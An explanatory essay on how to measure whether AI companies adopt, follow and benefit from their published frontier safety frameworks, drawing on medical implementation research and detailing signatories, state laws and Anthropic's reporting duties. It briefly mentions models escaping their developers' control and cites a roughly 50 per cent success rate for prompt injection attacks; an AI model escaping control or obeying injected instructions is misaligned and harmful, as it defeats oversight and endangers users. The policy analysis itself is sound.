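# Measuring adoption, fidelity and effect of voluntary AI safety frameworks

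## What voluntary safety frameworks are and what can be measured about them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. These are risks that could kill many people or do damage on a national scale, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Legislators in California and elsewhere have since passed laws requiring such documents. Researchers know more about which companies have published frameworks than about whether companies follow them, and they know even less about whether following them makes people safer.

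### What a framework contains

In a typical framework, the company names the risk domains it will watch, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each domain, it describes capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and lists the safeguards that go with each threshold. It also authorizes certain people or committees to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the company may release it. Specialists call the link between threshold and safeguard an if-then commitment, meaning that if tests show a model can do a certain thing, the company will take certain measures before going further.

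*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collects the wording of twelve companies' policies, including the second version of OpenAI's. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the accounts of possible harm that the thresholds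 are based on.

The wording leaves much to judgement, so two honest testers could look at the same results and disagree about how much help is "meaningful" or when a company has "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

Frameworks differ in how specific they are. NVIDIA's is fairly exact about who makes decisions. It scores models from one to five, and a model that scores four needs approval from a business unit leader, while a five goes to an independent committee, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm in context, and METR found no capability thresholds in its policy. Eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development, but only seven included a stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. This omission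 matters because an if-then commitment takes effect only when a test shows the dangerous capability, so a company that tests half-heartedly can keep all such commitments without ever having to act on them.

### From White House pledges to company policies

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. The companies committed to these kinds of activity but did not tie particular test results to particular responses.

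Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, after METR had proposed the idea earlier that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks for their most capable models and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. Four more joined later. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to a November update from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

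Companies have also continued to make pledges of the older sort. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but had not released the text when CBS News reported on it in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026). Outsiders cannot check anyone's practice against an unpublished text, so researchers can study only published frameworks.

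### How far the frameworks are still voluntary

In late 2026, a large developer in California must publish a framework and follow it, but still has a great deal of choice about what to put in it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (statute text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up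 to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A single maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the previous year's revenue for any company subject to these duties.

The Act lists subjects but sets no thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Companies may also revise what they have designed. They must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change, but nothing in the Act obliges them to keep a commitment they have openly withdrawn. Because a company faces legal penalties for breaking its own rules,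 its lawyers also have a reason to prefer modest ones. Perfect compliance may therefore show only that the company wrote cautious commitments.

Following California, New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), and Illinois enacted a third in July 2026. Of the three, only the Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Repeat violations of the Illinois law can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Its audit and framework requirements begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regard the three laws together as a de facto national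 standard, since developers of advanced models operate in all three states. In September 2026, however, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. These companies may voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which offers a way to meet those duties. Signatories with the most advanced models must, among other things, define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

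Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law and other regulatory requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require. Anyone measuring Anthropic's conduct therefore has to decide which document to measure it against. A lapse under the compliance framework can lead to a fine, but a lapse under the voluntary policy probably cannot unless the company also misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids that separately, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

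### What medicine learned about published guidance

Medicine has had this problem for much longer. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a condition, which a medical society or health agency draws from research and publishes for clinicians. By the 1990s it was clear that clinicians often didn't change their practice after a guideline was published, including some who knew the guideline and agreed with it, and that patients missed treatments the evidence supported. Implementation research developed in response. Its researchers measure how much of the recommended care patients receive, look for the reasons they don't receive the rest, and test ways to help them get it.

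The shortfalls can be large even where an organisation has set out to deliver a programme. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) reviews several examples. Staff delivered one violence prevention programme as often and for as long as its designers prescribed in only a little over half of cases. At a residential centre for adolescents with drug problems, staff spent about half the required hours on the prescribed activities, according to their logs. In another study, family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones, although the doctors themselves supplied the data on what they did.

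The comparison with AI is imperfect, as the finding about wording shows. Doctors follow guidelines that other people wrote, while an AI company writes the framework it follows. The company can therefore benefit from vague wording in a way that a doctor cannot, because it is hard to show that a company broke a vague promise. Medicine's distinctions apply to AI much better than its statistical methods do, since most of those methods are hard to borrow when there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with a great many doctors.

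The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, issued in 2008, has drawn an unusual amount of this research. It is a single page of nineteen items that the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before anaesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body, and check for allergies. Before the incision, everyone in the room states their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the end, a nurse confirms the count of instruments, sponges and needles, and the team reviews what the patient will need in recovery. These steps are technically easy, but they are designed to catch the omissions that skilled people make under pressure. The checklist is unusually easy to study because an observer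 can watch nearly every item happen and hospitals already record deaths and complications. An AI safety framework is harder to study because it runs to many pages and most of what it promises happens out of public view.

### Adoption, fidelity, adequacy and effect

A hospital adopts a checklist when its director announces that every team will use it. Fidelity is whether the teams then stop and talk, rather than tick the boxes after the patient has gone. Effect is whether stopping to talk saves lives. The same distinctions apply to AI companies and their safety frameworks.

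Adoption is a company's formal decision to commit to a framework, which it shows by signing or publishing one. Fidelity is how closely the company's practice matches the text. Carroll and colleagues break adherence down into content, coverage, frequency and duration. This breakdown is useful here because a company might run the right test (content) but on only some of its models (coverage), or run it once when the framework calls for repetition (frequency).

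Adequacy is whether a framework would reduce risk enough if the company followed it exactly. The safeguards may be weak even if the company applies every one it promised. For example, the November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that, by developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

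Effect is the difference the framework makes to outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a company tests for dangerous abilities, finds one, and adds safeguards that work. Fidelity is high and the framework is adequate, but if the company's engineers would have done all of this anyway, the framework had no effect. This is a realistic possibility. Anthropic describes its compliance document as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years, and a document cannot have caused practices that came before it.

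### Why a null result is ambiguous

A study that compares companies before and after they adopt frameworks could find no fall in harmful incidents for several reasons, though a critic will conclude that frameworks do not work. The table sets them out. A "sound" framework is one that would reduce risk enough if a company followed it.

| | The framework is sound | The framework is not sound |
|---|---|---|
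| **The company follows it** | Risk should fall | No adequate reduction: the idea has failed |
| **The company does not follow it** | No benefit: nobody carried the idea out | No benefit, and stricter compliance would not bring an adequate one |

Three of the four cells are compatible with the critic's finding, but only two of them support the conclusion. Carroll and colleagues use the term "Type III error" for confusing a badly implemented programme with one that was inadequate to begin with. They cite a study of a training programme for parents, in which parenting improved significantly where the trainers kept closely to the programme and much less where they did not. A researcher who averaged over all the trainers without recording fidelity would have underrated the programme.

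Audits, penalties or more safety staff might help if a company is ignoring a sound framework. But if the framework itself is unsound, the company needs different thresholds or better safeguards, and enforcing the existing text more strictly only makes it spend more on measures that don't work. A year without a serious incident is no evidence that a framework works if the company wasn't following it.

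Fidelity and adequacy are matters of degree, which the table reduces to categories. A partly sound framework that is loosely followed may do some good. A study could find no effect even in the top left cell, either because the company would have behaved just as well without a framework or because the harms are too rare to measure.

Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether safety frameworks are effective, because of questions about both companies' compliance and the soundness of the frameworks themselves. They find few outside assessments of compliance, partly because most of the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. They cite a study showing that companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others, and they expect similar unevenness here. They also report doubts about the frameworks' clarity, scope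 and the robustness of their thresholds. The frameworks concentrate on a few domains and give less attention to risks such as unlawful surveillance. The frameworks also usually lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and do not fully match international risk management standards.

For these reasons, we do not know whether the frameworks work, but that is not evidence that they fail. Some of these reasons may become weaker, as the Illinois audits should produce better evidence on fidelity from 2028 onwards. However, those audits will assess compliance, so a company with an inadequate framework could pass every year.

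## Counting adoption: how many companies and how much of their work

Two papers from 2025 disagree about how many companies had broken a promise to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, names six companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments and then published no framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight.

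The official list explains the gap. The UK government first posted *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and added more organisations on 7 February 2025. The additions included Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the documents, accounts for all twenty signatories. Twelve had published a framework and six had not. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling and colleagues leave IBM and Samsung out of both their lists, while the paper on China evidently counts them as defaulters.

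| Position in late 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul or later, framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Signed, narrower document published | IBM, Samsung |
| Signed, no framework found | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI) |
| Never signed, framework published | DeepSeek |
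| Never signed, no framework found | Alibaba |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, confirms that three companies in the third row, Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba, still had no published framework in June 2026. The entries for the other four companies in that row come from METR's index as of December 2025 and are worth rechecking before use.

DeepSeek published a risk management policy on its website on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The policy names four areas of risk (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), sorts unreleased models into three tiers and sets out how the company approves a release. With these contents it qualifies as a safety framework, although DeepSeek never promised one at Seoul.

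### What to divide by

The share of signatories that published a framework measures whether companies keep their word. Twelve of twenty did, or 60 per cent. This is a fair test of the Seoul commitments but a poor guide to the industry, because reluctant companies can choose not to sign. Companies that did not sign, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, do not affect the rate whether or not they publish a framework.

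Adding signatories of other pledges to the count would mix companies that made different promises. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that some of the wording is identical to Seoul's, but that the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company will do if a model reaches them, while the Chinese text has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models.

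For questions about risk, it makes more sense to measure adoption as a share of the companies whose models could do the most damage. The Future of Life Institute's nine companies are one version of that group. By June 2026, five of them had published a framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), or six counting DeepSeek. Five of the nine had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, though xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The two groups of five differ because Meta published a framework but declined to sign the Code, while Mistral signed the Code but published no framework. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories have to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have one that only regulators can read.

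Which companies count as frontier developers can be disputed. The EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this group includes GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. California's threshold is ten times higher. Both thresholds measure the computation used in training rather than what a model can do. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was close to the best American models at finding and exploiting security flaws. If a compute threshold excluded Z.ai, a study of hacking risk would omit one of the companies most relevant to it.

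Counting models instead of companies can change the result far more, because a company needs to test only one model to appear on a list of companies that test. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). This figure measures disclosure, which is narrower than adoption, and the companies may have tested more models in private. The denominator also includes releases from before anyone had written a framework, and presumably many small models that no framework would cover. Comparing 3.6 per cent with 60 per cent therefore does not show that Chinese companies are seventeen times worse.

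The number of users is the hardest denominator to obtain, because companies don't report it on a common basis and nobody can count the people who run their own copy of an open model. Counting users instead of companies can also reverse the result. Suppose one company with a framework serves 900 million people and nine companies without one serve 100 million between them. Adoption is then 10 per cent by company and 90 per cent by user. The user figure is better for harms that grow with everyday use, such as bad medical advice. It is nearly useless for biological weapons, where a single user is enough to cause the harm, and it leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

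The numerator also needs a rule for which policies count as adoption. METR's *Common Elements* checks policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. Six of the twelve policies contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains four. Requiring all nine would halve the adoption rate among signatories, at least for the versions in force in December 2025.

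| Group | Rule for counting a framework | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories except IBM and Samsung | Framework for severe risks | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| All signatories | Framework for severe risks | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| All signatories | IBM's and Samsung's documents also accepted | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| All signatories | All nine of METR's elements present | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Nine leading developers, June 2026 | Framework for severe risks | 5 of 9 | 56% |
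| The same nine, with DeepSeek's December policy | Framework for severe risks | 6 of 9 | 67% |

### RE-AIM and why the rates multiply

Health researchers faced a similar problem with programmes that did well in trials but then made little difference to the public. In 1999 Russell Glasgow, Thomas Vogt and Shawn Boles proposed RE-AIM, a scheme named after the initials of the five things it measures. Reach is the share of the intended people who take part. Effectiveness is how much the programme helps them. Adoption is the share of settings, such as clinics, that agree to run it. Implementation is how closely staff follow its design, and maintenance is whether it lasts. The scheme also covers whether the people and clinics that take part resemble those that don't.

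For AI, companies take the place of clinics, and models or uses take the place of patients. Implementation corresponds to fidelity. Effectiveness is the share of risk that a framework removes where a company follows it.

The rates multiply because each one applies only to what the step before has left. Take 100 models that all carry the same risk, with invented figures:

- Companies that have adopted a framework own 80 of the models.
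- Their frameworks cover three quarters of those, which leaves 60.
- The companies do what the text requires for four fifths of the 60, which leaves 48.
- Two years later they are still doing it for 85 per cent of the 48, or about 41.
- Where they do it, the safeguards remove 60 per cent of the risk.

The total reduction is about 24 per cent, even though no rate was below 60 per cent and a press release could truthfully report 80 per cent adoption. A gain of ten percentage points increases the total most when it is made to the lowest rate. Raising effectiveness from 60 to 70 per cent would increase the total by a sixth, while raising maintenance from 85 to 95 per cent would increase it by less than an eighth.

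Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the researcher measures each rate among the models that passed the previous step. For example, two companies might have equal numbers of equally risky models. One covers all its models and follows its framework for all of them, while the other covers a fifth and follows its framework for a fifth of those. Average coverage and average fidelity are both 60 per cent, so multiplying them gives 36 per cent. But the companies actually follow their frameworks for 52 per cent of all their models, because the company with higher coverage also has higher fidelity. Fidelity measured across all the covered models is about 87 per cent, and multiplying that by the 60 per cent coverage gives the correct figure. A real calculation would also need to weight models by risk, and nobody has agreed on the weights.

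The share of risk that frameworks could remove cannot exceed the adoption rate, provided that both are weighted the same way, because none of the other rates can exceed 100 per cent. Companies without a framework may still take precautions, so the adoption rate does not set an upper limit on safety. Axios reported that Z.ai, for instance, held back the model weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

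### Reach and depth inside one company

A company that has adopted a framework may apply it to very little of its work. Reach is the share of a company's models and uses that the framework covers, and depth is how much of the framework's content the company applies to them. A company with one flagship model and nine smaller ones might apply every safeguard to the flagship and none to the rest. Its depth is complete for the flagship, but its reach is 10 per cent by model, and perhaps 90 per cent by user if most customers choose the flagship.

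To measure reach, a researcher first needs a list of the company's models, including unreleased ones. Most frameworks apply to "frontier" models, and the company often decides which of its models qualify. Samsung's document covers on-device AI, so a large Samsung model run in a data centre could fall outside it. A cloud company may also sell access to another company's model, so the same use might be covered by both companies' frameworks or by neither.

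Internal use is easy to miss because it leaves few public traces. Developers use new models for their own coding and research before release, and a framework that applies only at release doesn't cover that period. Companies have started to close this gap. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind added internal deployment to its framework, and it urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely inside the company. DeepSeek's tiers apply to unreleased models from the start. Since internal use is on California's list, large developers should omit it less often.

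A framework may also bind only some of a company's business units, which complicates the count. Google signed the Seoul commitments, but its AI division, Google DeepMind, wrote the framework, so a researcher needs to know whether it also binds the people who build Google's other products. At Alibaba, the Qwen team and a company-wide security team share the safety work, so a future framework from one might not bind the other.

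Whether a release counts can depend on which version of a framework is taken as the start of adoption. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when its framework was still a draft, and published the final version in August. Counting from the final version would leave Grok 4 out. Counting from the draft would include it, along with capability thresholds that xAI later removed.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has two framework documents. It published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, and presents it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI still counts as one company in a count of adoption, but a measure of depth needs a separate row for each document because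 the two may cover different models.

### One company in depth or many companies thinly

Suppose a funder or regulator could either bring one company to near-perfect practice or get ten companies to improve modestly. The better choice depends on how the risk is distributed. The table below, which again uses invented figures, shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, assuming each company's chance of causing one is independent of the others'.

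| | No frameworks | One company removes all its risk | All ten cut their risk by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies at 2% each | 18.3% | 16.6% | 14.0% |
| A leader at 15%, nine others at 0.3% each | 17.3% | 2.7% (the leader) | 13.0% |

When ten companies are similar, perfect safety practice at one of them achieves little, because the other nine can still cause a disaster. When one company is far ahead, nearly all the risk depends on its own practice, and a high adoption rate among the others is almost irrelevant.

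How much the number of companies matters also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so for misuse the number of companies covered matters a great deal. Excellent safeguards at Anthropic do little against an attacker who can download an equally capable open model. The dangers of someone stealing a model's weights, or of a model escaping its developer's control, are greatest where the most capable models are. Half-measures may achieve almost nothing against these dangers, since a thief needs only one way in. In that case, the assumption that every company can cut its risk by a quarter with a quarter of the effort fails, and thorough adoption at the leading companies matters more.

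At the end of 2026, several companies are close together at the frontier and some developers of open models are not far behind. The number of companies that adopt a framework therefore matters more for misuse, while the share of each leading company's work that the framework covers matters more for theft and loss of control. A single adoption rate cannot track both, so it would be better to publish the rate for all companies above a stated level of capability, along with a measure of how much work is covered at the top three or four.

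### Recording what happens after adoption

Researchers on AI frameworks have recorded maintenance less than any other part of RE-AIM, and the maintenance rate depends heavily on how maintenance is defined. All twelve frameworks on METR's index were still available in December 2025, so the rate was 100 per cent if maintenance means staying available. It drops to 33 per cent if maintenance means being updated, because only four of the twelve showed an update since publication (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's). Meta has since issued a second version, which raises that figure to at least 42 per cent.

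A company may leave its framework unchanged for reasons other than neglect. Several of these documents were less than a year old at the time, and a company that has released no new frontier model may have had nothing to revise. A better test is to compare the framework's history with the company's releases and its own promises. METR found a provision for updates in all twelve policies. If that provision sets a date for a review and the company misses it, a researcher can record a lapse without judging the company's intent.

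Frequent revision makes it hard to know which text applied when. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, including two in April 2026. A dataset needs an archived copy of each version and the dates it was in force, so that researchers can match every model release to the text that governed it. It should also record which commitments each revision removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. All four have also updated their frameworks, so a measure that treats every update as an improvement would give them credit for weakening or dropping those pledges.

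Researchers should code withdrawal separately from replacement by a new version and from silence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments in 2024 but was absent from a second round in 2025. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek renounced the pledge, so the evidence supports only "did not renew". Coding the absence as a withdrawal would have been hard to reconcile with the policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026.

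Some apparent withdrawals come from record-keeping. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Its 2026 edition lists the framework as not published, and METR consistently listed Z.ai among the companies without one. The likeliest explanation is a coding error, but a researcher who compared only the two editions would report that Z.ai had abandoned its framework. Keeping a copy of the document behind every "yes" prevents this, because a company would not be recorded as withdrawing a framework without a document showing that it had one.

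## Turning a framework's text into items that can be checked

An archived copy of a framework shows what a company had promised on a given date, but nobody can check a whole policy at once. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is 21 pages long, and there is no single answer to whether Anthropic follows it. A researcher has to break the text into items, each a single statement that evidence could show to be true or false. For example, "Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months of the last one" is an item, but "Anthropic takes risk reporting seriously" is not, because no date or document could prove or disprove it.

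Researchers who skip this work can end up judging a programme that was never carried out as described. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) cites a study of a programme for ex-offenders in which only one participant in twenty had received what the evaluators described, so the outcomes of the others were not evidence about the programme.

### From a paragraph to a list of items

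In its policy, for example, Anthropic promises to promptly investigate employees' reports that the company may have broken its own rules, take proportionate corrective action if a report proves true, document its findings, and update its Board every quarter. Turning this passage into checkable items takes five steps.

1. Extract each commitment. The researcher copies every sentence in which the company undertakes to do something, with the version number, and leaves out statements of belief. Optional promises ("may", "aim to") stay in the list with a flag.
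2. Mark the trigger, the actor, the action and the deadline. Here an employee's report is the trigger, the company is the actor, and "promptly" is all there is of a deadline. The researcher can propose a number, say 30 days, but must present it as the researcher's own and not as Anthropic's.
3. Split the commitment until each item contains one action. Investigating, correcting and documenting become three items, and correcting has a further trigger, since it applies only if the report proves true. The quarterly update is a fourth item, which the calendar triggers.
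4. Mark the core items, the ones without which the rest would achieve little. An investigation is core here, because there is nothing to correct or document without one.
5. Decide in advance what evidence will count. For the quarterly update, dated Board papers from every quarter would show the item met, and a complete set of papers with no update in one quarter would show it unmet. A blog post in which the company mentions briefing its Board would leave it unknown.

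Deciding which items are core is harder for AI than for medicine. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking a programme's designers which components are essential or, better, comparing results across sites that carried out different components. If nobody knows which components are essential, they conclude, researchers have to measure fidelity to the whole programme. AI researchers don't have comparable outcome data, so they can only argue from how a safeguard is supposed to work. Testing for dangerous capabilities can safely be marked as core, since every if-then commitment depends on it. Where the choice is less obvious, it is wise to publish scores for the full list as well as for the core items.

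The evidence rules need to come first because a researcher who already knows what a company did will be tempted to adjust them. In an Australian trial, Camões-Costa, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), *Assessing the fidelity of a behavioural intervention involving academic detailing*, studied training sessions that introduced family doctors to a guideline on work-related mental illness. Before the sessions began, they drew up a form for scoring the fidelity of each one out of 15: one point for length, seven for content, three for how often the leaders referred to the guideline, and four for coverage, which included attendance. After all 35 sessions, an independent statistician picked eight recordings at random, and two assessors listened to each. Scores averaged 89.2 per cent and ranged from 80 to 100.

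A form drawn up early can still include poor criteria. The trial's researchers gave more points for more references to the guideline, although they had no optimal number in mind. Random sampling also only partly suits frontier developers. They make so few major releases that a reviewer should check all of them, but sampling is useful for frequent events, such as requests to exempt a customer from a safeguard.

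### What belongs in a fidelity score

The four parts of adherence that Carroll and colleagues distinguish convert readily into items for a safety framework.

| Part of adherence | In a health programme | As an item for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Staff deliver the prescribed material | The company tested for every threat named in its framework |
| Coverage | Everyone who should take part does so | It tested every model in scope, including those it uses only internally |
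| Frequency | Sessions happen as often as prescribed | It repeated the tests at each promised interval |
| Duration | The programme lasts as long as prescribed | It kept the safeguard running for as long as the model was in use |

The shortfalls that Anthropic (2026) listed on its policy page in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy, show why the distinctions matter. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, a lapse of frequency. The lapses of content were that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks, and the wording left it unclear whether that required a change to the policy.

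A single item, "Anthropic evaluated its models", would have hidden these lapses. But listing only the failures would give a three-day delay the same weight as a weak test, although a late test that finds a danger is far more useful than an on-time test that misses it. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Researchers can record the size of each departure beside the yes or no so that readers can judge for themselves.

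Other factors make fidelity easier or harder to achieve but are not part of it. Carroll and colleagues list four of these factors, which they call moderators, and Hasson adds context and recruitment.

| Moderator | What to find out at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Complexity | How many teams must act before one commitment is complete, and how exact is the wording? |
| Facilitation, such as manuals, training and feedback | Do testers have a written protocol, and does anyone tell them when they depart from it? |
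| Quality of delivery | How hard do testers try to draw out what a model can do? |
| Responsiveness of participants | Do engineers and executives see the tests as useful or as a hurdle? |
| Context | Is a rival about to release a model, or has the law changed? |
| Recruitment | How do models enter the testing process, and which ones never do? |

These answers do not earn points, but they help explain a low score and suggest what might raise it. In one exercise programme for women with hip fractures, the designers watched the trainers at work and told them where they departed from the plan, and fidelity was high. But Carroll and colleagues caution that some claims about the benefits of such support are not based on empirical research.

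Carroll and colleagues treat quality of delivery as part of fidelity when there is a clear benchmark to measure it against, and otherwise as a possible moderator. For example, if a company promises to draw out a model's full capabilities, a cursory test breaks that promise and should lower the fidelity score. If the company promises only to test the model, the same test complies, and its weakness belongs in the notes on quality.

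Hasson begins one stage earlier, with a logic model, a chart of how each part of a programme should lead to the result. For a safety framework, it might run from a test, to a judgement that the AI model has reached a threshold, to stronger safeguards, to fewer successful attempts at misuse. Researchers can use the chart to find steps that no item covers. For example, if no item covers the judgement, they could confirm that a company ran every test and installed every safeguard it decided on, but miss that it had ignored a worrying result.

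### The reporting duties in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 is a good text to practise on because many of its firmest promises concern documents. Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports, which describe the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place and its reasons for going ahead. The table lists ten items drawn from these promises. The Trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's Board.

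| Item | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | The calendar | Six months after the last | Publication dates |
| Describe a recent state of affairs | Each report | Coverage date no more than 30 days before publication | The two dates |
| Cover every publicly deployed model | Each report | Publication | The report and a list of public models |
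| Cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Anthropic determines that a model does so | Publication | Internal model list and risk assessments |
| Analyse such a model between reports | The same determination, if no public analysis covers risks as great | 30 days after it | Dated record of the determination |
| Send the report, decisions and internal feedback to the Board and the Trust | Approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "Promptly" | Dated messages or minutes |
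| Disclose each redaction | A redaction in the public version | Publication | Both versions side by side |
| Give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Each report | None | Access records |
| Have the Board and the Trust approve the report | Comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | None | Minutes and the reasons for the decision |
| Complete a full external review | The report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Reviewers get the report within a week of the Board and the Trust | The review and dated correspondence |

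A researcher can check the first two items from published dates. Anthropic issued its first Risk Report in February 2026, under a version of the policy that took effect on the 24th. The next came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, within six months of that date. Its coverage date was 15 July, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That is exactly 30 days before publication, the longest gap the second item allows. The next report is due by 14 February 2027. A researcher also has to decide whether to count a report after only two months as a breach, since it would contradict Anthropic's wording, "every 3-6 months", but would probably harm no one.

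The items on internal models are much harder to check, because their deadlines apply only once Anthropic makes a determination, which it may never do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and discusses one called "Model 2", but an outsider cannot tell whether it should have discussed others. Knowing when staff assessed each internal model and what they concluded would help, but Anthropic has not promised to publish that information, so its absence is a reason to score the item unknown rather than unmet.

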